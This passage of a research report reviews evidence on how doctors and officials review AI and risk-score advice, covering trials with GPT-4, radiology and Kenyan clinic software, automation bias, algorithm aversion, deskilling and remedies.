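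In a second trial, much the same team gave 92 doctors up to five cases with questions that had no single right answer (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*). In one case, a scan finds a two-centimetre lump by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best if the patient is unlikely to come back, but repeat scans may be better if she doesn't have long to live. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and doctors without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The scores are low because the marking scheme gave credit for every reasonable point, and nobody makes every one.

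The researchers acknowledge that some of this gain may come from longer answers. The marking scheme gave marks for correct points and took none away for wrong ones, so a doctor who copied more of GPT-4's suggestions could score higher without making a better decision. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

The two trials don't establish that GPT-4 helps more with treatment than with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, cautions that differences in the tasks, the scoring or the way doctors used the model could also explain the contrast. For instance, doctors in the management trial had basic instruction in using GPT-4 and someone on hand to help.

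Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether a better procedure would help doctors with diagnosis. They used the first trial's format and marking scheme. They set up a version of GPT-4 to compare its own assessment with the doctor's, point out where they disagreed and comment on both assessments. Doctors pasted the whole case into the program, so they didn't need to be good at writing questions. Of the 70 doctors, 27 consulted the model from the start. The other 43 wrote down their own answers first and could revise them after consulting it.

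| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, model answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

(The summary of the third paper gives 90% for the model alone, while its results section gives 87%.)

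The doctors in the third trial gained more from the model than those in the first, which suggests that the procedure matters. But the 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the model, so part of their improvement may come from looking at the case a second time. After they consulted the model, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

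A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. The researchers told the model to assess each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested it didn't always do so. If the model's opinion moves towards the doctor's, the two will share more mistakes, and comparing their opinions will reveal fewer.

Doctors with the model did not score higher than the model alone in any of these trials. The doctors who saw the model's assessment first came closest to reviewing its output, and they showed no sign of improving it. However, the gaps in the last two trials are small enough to be due to chance. All three trials also used versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

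### Reading images

In a written case, the doctor and the model have the same information, but in a hospital the doctor often knows more, which is a common argument for keeping her involved. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested this argument by having professional radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with an AI system's predictions, the image with the patient's history, and the image with both. The AI system used only the image.

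The patient's history improved the radiologists' readings, but the AI's predictions didn't improve them on average. The predictions contained useful information that would have helped the radiologists if they had combined it correctly with their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, which *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) calls automation neglect. They also found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same image they had just read.

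An invented example illustrates the two mistakes. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds, which raises the probability to 25%. The AI's prediction by itself would multiply the odds by six. If it were independent of her reading, the probability would rise to 67%. But the AI has partly responded to the same shadow, so suppose its prediction only triples her odds. The correct probability is then 50%. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap will say 67%, and one who trusts the AI too little, doubling the odds instead of tripling them, will say 40%.

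The two mistakes have opposite effects here, but a radiologist can't count on them to cancel out, because the overlap varies from case to case and is hard for her to judge. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both.

An average effect near zero can also result from gains for some radiologists and losses for others. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists and found that the effect varied widely. Years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI tools didn't reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists didn't consistently gain more than stronger ones. The AI's errors had a stronger influence, since inaccurate predictions made the radiologists'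 readings worse. A hospital therefore can't choose good reviewers by experience and would have to measure how each one performs with the system.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it reported a clot and 97% of the time when it reported none. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots, while others accepted nearly all.

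The radiologists also became less likely to reject the clots that the software reported. They rejected 30% at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, and agreement rates can't distinguish between the two. Patient mortality didn't change, although each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled. This is mildly reassuring, but most patients who have such a scan would survive whatever the radiologist decided, so overall mortality is an insensitive measure of missed clots.

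### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the record of a visit to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, while the officer is still filling it in. The officer sees a green tick if the model flags no problems, a yellow bell if there is advice she can choose to open, or a red warning that she must acknowledge before continuing. The model reviews the officer's decisions, but she also reviews its warnings and can override them.

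*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda gave the software to a randomly chosen half of the officers. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had it. In the study's main seven weeks, officers with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the software and about 57% without it.

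The panel read only the records, and officers with the software wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The panel's doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the software group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

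The software had little effect until Penda pressed officers to act on its warnings. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% lower in the software group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda then arranged coaching from colleagues and showed officers how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the comparison group, where the software recorded its warnings without showing them, the share stayed at about 40%.

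Encouraging officers to follow warnings helps only if the warnings are usually right. The panel found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green tick, so the warnings were informative. But the panel found no diagnostic error in the other 54% of visits with a red warning, so officers had some reason to use their own judgment.

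In a later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, including returns with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the software and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

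After adjustment for clinic and officer, the result reversed and favoured the software, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The reversal is probably due to the mix of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the software group but only 9% of the others, and if treatment fails more often there, the raw figures make the software look worse than it is. With or without adjustment, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

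Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the software group. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre that supported some of the researchers, put this result in its headline. But several decisions that the researchers measured directly hardly changed. Of the feverish patients whose antibiotic treatment they checked, 42% received the right treatment with the software and 46% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Officers in the two groups also diagnosed high blood pressure and child malnutrition at similar rates.

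The trial also shows how officers used their power to override the model. Experts examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72%. Officers evidently rejected or only partly followed a lot of good advice. However, the experts knew what the model had advised, which may have made them less sympathetic to officers who disagreed. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody rewarded officers for following the warnings.

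The trial could have missed a real benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from advice that officers can ignore. The comparison group may also have already learned from AI advice, since Penda had introduced an earlier version of the software in 2024. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which officers with the software initially triggered a red warning fell over time from 45% to 35%. If officers kept their improved habits after losing access, their patients would have benefited without the software.

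### The Pneumonia Severity Index

A tool from the pneumonia research described earlier did reach patients. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) derived the Pneumonia Severity Index from 14,199 inpatients, the same group that the machine-learning researchers used. Doctors can work out the index on paper. A patient's score starts at their age in years, minus 10 for women. The doctor then adds points for problems such as cancer (30), confusion (20) or a pulse of at least 125 (10). Patients with 90 points or fewer count as low-risk, as do all patients aged 50 or under who have none of the listed illnesses and no dangerous vital signs.

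Fine and colleagues checked the index on another 38,039 inpatients and on the 2,287 patients whose data the neural network group used in 2005, some of whom were treated at home. The index placed 1,575 of this smaller group in the low-risk classes, and seven of them (0.4%) died. This is below the 1% the clinicians on the machine-learning project aimed for, but it doesn't show how the patients doctors admitted would have done at home.

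The index's 20 items don't include asthma or any other chronic lung disease, so a patient's asthma doesn't affect her score. Under the rule that the 1990s program learned, it would have counted in favour of sending her home. A 30-year-old woman with asthma who is wheezing badly and taking 28 breaths a minute gets no points for either problem, because the index doesn't include wheezing and counts a breathing rate only from 30 upwards. If she has none of the other listed problems, the index puts her in the safest class, and her doctor has to notice the danger and override the index.

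Two large trials tested the index with doctors who could do so. Marrie, Lau and colleagues (2000), in *A Controlled Trial of a Critical Pathway for Treatment of Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, randomly assigned 19 Canadian hospitals, with 1,743 patients, to continue as usual or to use the index together with a standard antibiotic and treatment guidelines. Hospitals that used the index admitted 31% of low-risk patients, compared with 49% at the others. Deaths, complications, readmissions and quality of life didn't differ between the groups.

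Yealy, Auble and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Increasing the Intensity of Implementing Pneumonia Guidelines*, studied 3,219 patients at 32 American emergency departments. All the departments received guidelines based on the index, but some received much more help putting them into practice. Departments with the least support treated 37.5% of low-risk patients at home, compared with 61.0% for those with moderate support and 61.9% for those with the most. Deaths and other safety outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups.

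Even where the index had the most influence, doctors admitted between 31% and 39% of the patients it classed as low-risk. They may have had good reasons for many of these admissions, such as a patient who couldn't keep tablets down or had nobody at home to look after her. Admissions were barely lower with the most intensive support than with moderate support, which would fit this explanation. But neither trial can show how many of these overrides were right.

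These trials resemble the one Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997, in which a model would pass if patients did at least as well and more of them went home. The index passed that test in Canada. Randomising whole hospitals, rather than individual doctors, made it less likely that doctors would pass the advice on to colleagues in the comparison group. However, the Canadian hospitals changed their antibiotics and other care at the same time, so the index may not be the only cause of the result. Every group in the American trial had the guidelines, so it mainly measured the effect of encouraging doctors to use them.

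Both trials support having doctors use the index rather than follow their usual practice. They don't show whether the doctor's review made the index safer, because neither trial had a group of patients who were sent home based on the index alone. Such a group would have been hard to justify ethically.

### Why better answers may not help patients

A model's advice can help a patient only if the doctor acts on it and the change affects the patient's recovery. Most patients in primary care get better even after a mistake. Suppose officers make treatment errors in 57% of visits without the software and 49% with it, the rounded figures from the first Penda study. Suppose also that treatment fails in 2% of patients without the software, and that an error doubles the risk of failure. The software would then prevent about one failure per 1,000 patients. By the standard formula, a trial would need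 nearly 300,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

Asking patients how they feel is cheaper, but their answers and behaviour can be misleading. In the first Penda study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. A tool that stops needless prescriptions could therefore make patients less satisfied.

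Written cases also come with the facts already collected. In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 scored 92% on summaries that clinicians had prepared. At Penda, the model depended on what the officer asked and typed in. In three of the 12 safety reports from the first study, no warning could have helped, because an officer never recorded the necessary detail or the patient left before care was complete.

The pneumonia trials could show a benefit with far fewer patients because the index was meant to spare people unnecessary hospital stays. The researchers could count that benefit as soon as a patient went home, and needed the death rates only to check that the change was safe. That check was weak for asthmatics. If they made up 3.4% of patients, as in the study by Terraneo and colleagues, the Canadian trial included only about 60 of them and the American trial about 110, too few for several extra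 deaths to be noticeable.

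## Why do reviewers miss a model's mistakes or overrule it wrongly?

In the later Kenyan trial, clinical officers disregarded a lot of sound advice. In other experiments, doctors showed automation bias by following advice that researchers had deliberately made wrong.

### How a wrong answer gets past a reviewer

A doctor who reads "pneumonia likely" before she looks at the X-ray starts from that answer and may not move far enough from it, which psychologists call anchoring. She also has less reason to check for heart failure if pneumonia explains why the patient is short of breath. Agreeing takes a few seconds, while disagreeing means working through the case herself, so she has a reason to agree when she is short of time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check.

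In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many because they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When residents kept their rating and changed only their confidence in it, trust in the AI was the main reason. The AI may have reassured them without making them look at the image again.

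### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how clinicians respond to a model that is systematically wrong, as the pneumonia models were about asthma. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients whose lungs were failing. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician assessed two patients alone, then six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

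Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had biased on purpose. One of these gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heatmaps that highlighted low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to pneumonia. Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time, and the predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

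| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the points lost to the biased model, but Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered the heatmaps obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong with the model.

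The study was an online survey in which clinicians always judged the two unaided cases first. Tiredness could have lowered their later scores, but it can't explain much of the loss, because the same clinicians improved with the accurate model.

A hospital could easily overlook harm of this kind. If 5% of its patients fell under a rule like the one about age and the rest got ordinary predictions, clinicians' overall accuracy would still rise by about two points, based on the figures without heatmaps. The hospital would probably consider the model a success.

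Random errors can mislead doctors too. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists, to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven types. Participants diagnosed each image alone, then again with help from a neural network. When the network showed a probability for each type, correct diagnoses rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The researchers then altered the probabilities in cases where the network was right, so that a randomly chosen wrong type had the highest probability. Among the 155 people in this comparison, the median change was a gain of 9.5% with the normal network and a loss of 6.3% with the faulty one, and every experience group was vulnerable to the errors.

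Participants changed 37.5% of the diagnoses they were unsure about and 14.7% of those they were confident in. Tschandl and colleagues took quick answers as a sign of confidence. Confident experts gained nothing even from the normal network, and the researchers suggest that these experts should ignore it. That wouldn't suit beginners, whose confidence is probably a less reliable sign that they are right. The least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted them even when they were confident.

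*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared levels of experience more directly. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

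| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are larger than the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones. The experiment had nobody read mammograms without advice, so its results can't separate the two effects.

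A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without software that marks possible aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery). Of the scans on which the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable on their own but only 23% with the software. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Experience may therefore completely protect readers from being misled by false alarms in some tasks, although each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

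### Wrong advice from language models

Language models raise another concern, because their fluent, confident text could make a wrong answer more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but identifies no study that has tested it directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that measured what happens when a language model's advice is wrong. Doctors worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants and required them all to complete training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases.

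According to Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx*, doctors given the error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those given the partly wrong ones averaged 73.3%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 23 points. The groups differed by 18.3 points in how often their first-choice diagnosis was right.

Patel presents this as the effect of exposure to AI, but both groups had the AI. The trial shows that doctors do worse with partly wrong advice than with correct advice, even after training. It doesn't show that they would have done better without any advice, though other work suggests this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below its unaided level.

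Training in the task itself may protect reviewers better than training in AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation in which 20 radiology residents saw wrong risk estimates for breast images. Residents further along in their training had much lower odds of adopting the AI's mistake (odds ratio 0.09), though 20 people are too few to say how much lower.

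Evidence from real use is scarcer. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in which clinicians let 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations into the final clinical record.

### When errors are rare

Researchers plant many errors because they need enough of them to study. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the ChatGPT trial, half of one group's cases contained an error. A model in routine use may be wrong far less often.

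Suppose a model makes one error in 200 outputs and a reviewer checks 100 outputs a day. She will see one error every two days on average. If errors occur at random, she will see none on about 61% of days, and none in about one five-day week in 12. If she approved everything unread, she would be right 99.5% of the time. She also won't hear about most of the errors she misses, so her experience gives her little reason to keep looking carefully.

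People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled scans of airport baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. They gave up searching sooner when they rarely found anything. If reviewing a model's outputs works the same way, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors in routine use than in experiments where errors are more common.

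Rare errors also do less damage in total. Based on the figures for very experienced radiologists, average accuracy is 71% when 30% of suggestions are wrong and 82% when one in 200 is. But when errors are that rare, a reviewer who wrongly overturns just 1% of the correct outputs lowers accuracy even if she catches every error.

A hospital would struggle to find out how vigilant she is. In 20 working days she reviews 2,000 outputs, about ten of them wrong. If she catches five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from 19% to 81%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in her catch rate from 80% to 60%, the hospital would need about 80 errors from before the drop and 80 from after it, by the standard formula. That means 16,000 outputs, or 160 working days, in each period. Somebody would also have to recheck the outputs she approved, since nobody records the errors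 she misses.

The hospital could get an answer sooner by planting errors, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. But this makes errors more common, which may keep the reviewer more alert. Her work could improve as a result, and the test could then overstate how well she would perform without planted errors.

### Overruling a model that is right

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes people's tendency to reject a model's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgment. In the experiments, people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and then chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, often their own. Those who had already seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform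 the human. People lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which an algorithm's early errors made people sceptical of its later advice. This is a problem for human review because a reviewer's job is to look for the model's mistakes, and a reviewer who catches a bad error early may go on to reject a lot of good advice. Wang and Baiocchi also describe alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many warnings start to ignore them.

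But people don't generally distrust algorithms. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain the difference from the earlier experiments. Experts were an exception. They gave the advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

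People are also more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. An organisation could use this finding to limit overrides without losing its reviewers' cooperation. But the result also suggests that people value the power to override for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

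The same reviewer can both miss a model's mistakes and overrule it wrongly. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight on average, while those in Dratsch's followed many wrong suggestions. These results are compatible because a doctor who moves halfway towards every piece of advice gains too little from good advice and is still misled by bad advice. Telling her to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would reduce one failure but increase the other.

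Even after a justified override, a reviewer has to keep checking a system that goes on to make further decisions about the patient, because it may make new mistakes. Chen and colleagues ran several AI systems through hospital cases stage by stage and tested two responses to a system's first error. Simply rejecting the error and telling the system to reconsider resolved 24.8% of the errors, while telling it what was wrong, what to do instead and why resolved 73.6%. However, 30.2% of the systems' continuations after a detailed correction contained a new and potentially unsafe element, compared with 19.7% after a simple rejection.

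### Does review wear out the skill it depends on?

A reviewer can recognise a wrong answer only if she could do much of the task herself, and she may lose that ability if a model usually does it for her. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor looks.

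Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software, which doctors then used in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

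The study was observational, so something other than the software could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose their skill within three months.

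The examinations with the software support his doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is also below the 28.4% found before the software was introduced. Perhaps the doctors' skill had declined and the software only partly made up for it, but a heavier workload or healthier patients would produce the same pattern. The doctors might also have searched less carefully without the software because they had come to expect its help, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The kind of trial Wang and Baiocchi propose could separate the software's effect from those of workload and patients' health.

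People can also learn from models. Heatmaps in the skin study showed that, for one precancerous condition, the network gave unusual weight to the skin around the lesion. Sun damage there is a sign of the condition that people often miss. When Tschandl and colleagues taught medical students to look for it, correct diagnoses of the condition rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. But the students learned a general rule and applied it themselves, which is different from routinely approving a model's answers.

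### What helps a reviewer?

Regulators have favoured explanations more than any other remedy, but the results are disappointing. Heatmaps barely reduced the damage from Jabbour's biased models, and they may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap, but the last gain was not statistically significant. Berger and colleagues found more promising results for explanations in studies where participants also learned the correct answers.

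In theory, reviewers can use a model's confidence scores to decide which outputs to check. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which people predicted incomes with a model's help. The scores helped them judge when to trust the model but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The scores can also mislead reviewers. In the skin study, participants were more likely to change their diagnosis when the network gave a much higher score to another one, so a faulty network did the most damage when its confidence was high. A model that has learned a misleading pattern from consistent data will often give high confidence scores.

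A system could instead hide the predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. In place of a hidden prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them. These are the results for the conditions on which the model was wrong or, in a few cases, merely hidden:

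| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones than they did alone. They may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. Familiarity may help, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in these patients. No real system could identify its own errors this well, so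 in practice clinicians would still see some wrong predictions.

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's. Participants in the skin study did this, and the faulty network still misled them. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore makes reviewers rely less on the model without making them better at telling when it is wrong. It may still be worthwhile, because it keeps reviewers in practice and leaves a record of what they thought without the model.

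General training in AI didn't prevent the losses in the ChatGPT trial. Telling people about a particular model's faults looks more useful. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave some participants short descriptions of the kinds of cases a model tended to get wrong. The tasks were spotting fake reviews and classifying satellite images and birds. The descriptions could raise accuracy, partly because people overruled the model more often where it was weak and partly because they relied on it more where it was strong.

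Unlike the other remedies, warning reviewers about a model's fault gives them a reason to doubt some outputs more than others. But somebody has to discover the fault first, and a developer who knows about it may be able to repair the model instead. Warnings are therefore most useful for faults that developers understand but can't yet fix.

### Would a doctor have caught the asthma error?

Nobody tested whether a doctor who saw "low risk" beside an asthmatic patient's name would have overruled the rating. In a simple experiment, researchers could give doctors written cases of asthmatic patients with pneumonia, show half of them a misleadingly low risk score, and count how many doctors in each group sent the patient home.

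Many doctors would probably have noticed the mistake. They know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, and this knowledge probably helped create the misleading pattern in the first place. Doctors also don't follow low-risk labels blindly. In the Canadian trial of the Pneumonia Severity Index, they admitted 31% of the patients the index classed as low-risk. Jabbour's biased models mostly led clinicians to diagnose too much, and doctors may be more cautious about a prediction that favors doing less.

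On the other hand, "low risk" wouldn't look absurd for a fairly well patient with mild asthma. The doctor would probably assume that the model had taken the asthma into account, and she would see nothing on the screen to show that it had lowered the predicted risk. In Jabbour's study, clinicians could see that a model was relying on the wrong part of an X-ray, but most of the harm to their accuracy remained.

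She would also have little opportunity to learn. If 3.4% of pneumonia patients have asthma and she sees ten pneumonia patients a week, she will meet an asthmatic about once every three weeks. Suppose the model wrongly recommends home treatment for some of these patients, and their risk of dying at home is 4%, as in the earlier invented example. On average, 24 of every 25 she sent home would survive, and each survival would seem to confirm that the model was right.

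## What happens when officials review risk scores about children, defendants and job applicants?

Human review is hard to evaluate outside medicine because some mistakes never come to light. When a judge needlessly keeps a defendant in jail until his trial, neither she nor a researcher studying her decisions finds out that he would have stayed out of trouble. In medicine, a doctor's mistake may come to light if a patient who was wrongly sent home dies. However, most of the research outside medicine concerns real decisions by people who do the job every day.

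### Outcomes that nobody can see

Researchers call it the selective-labels problem when a decision determines which outcomes they can observe. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if a judge releases him, and a firm learns how well an applicant works only if a manager hires her. The pneumonia records had the same gap, since they covered only people in hospital. A child protection agency may find out later that a child it left at home came to harm, but after an investigation it can't tell what would have happened without one.

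Suppose a risk score favours releasing 100 defendants, and a judge overrides it for 20 of them and keeps them in jail. Of the 80 she releases, 12 commit a crime. Perhaps all 20 jailed defendants would have committed a crime if released, or perhaps none would have. The court's records would be the same either way, so they can't show whether her overrides were right.

Guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released does little to show whether judges do better than the score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) applied two extreme assumptions to the records of 62 bail judges, one that none of the jailed defendants would have offended or missed a court date and the other that all of them would have. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the score ranged from 0% to 98%.

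### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program calculates from records of the family's past contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. If the predicted risk that a child will enter foster care is in the top three bands, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

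For more than a year, a technical fault made the program read some of these records as zero, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. They could then compare reports with similar displayed scores to see whether workers treated those with wrong scores differently.

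Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the workers chose to have almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher investigated, and around 30% of the rest. Of the families they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half in the first group and 15% in the second. This suggests that the workers had chosen well, although the case-opening rates cover only families who were visited.

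Officials corrected scores that were too high less consistently. They investigated 66% of all reports that they couldn't drop without approval, and 57% of those whose scores should have been in a lower band.

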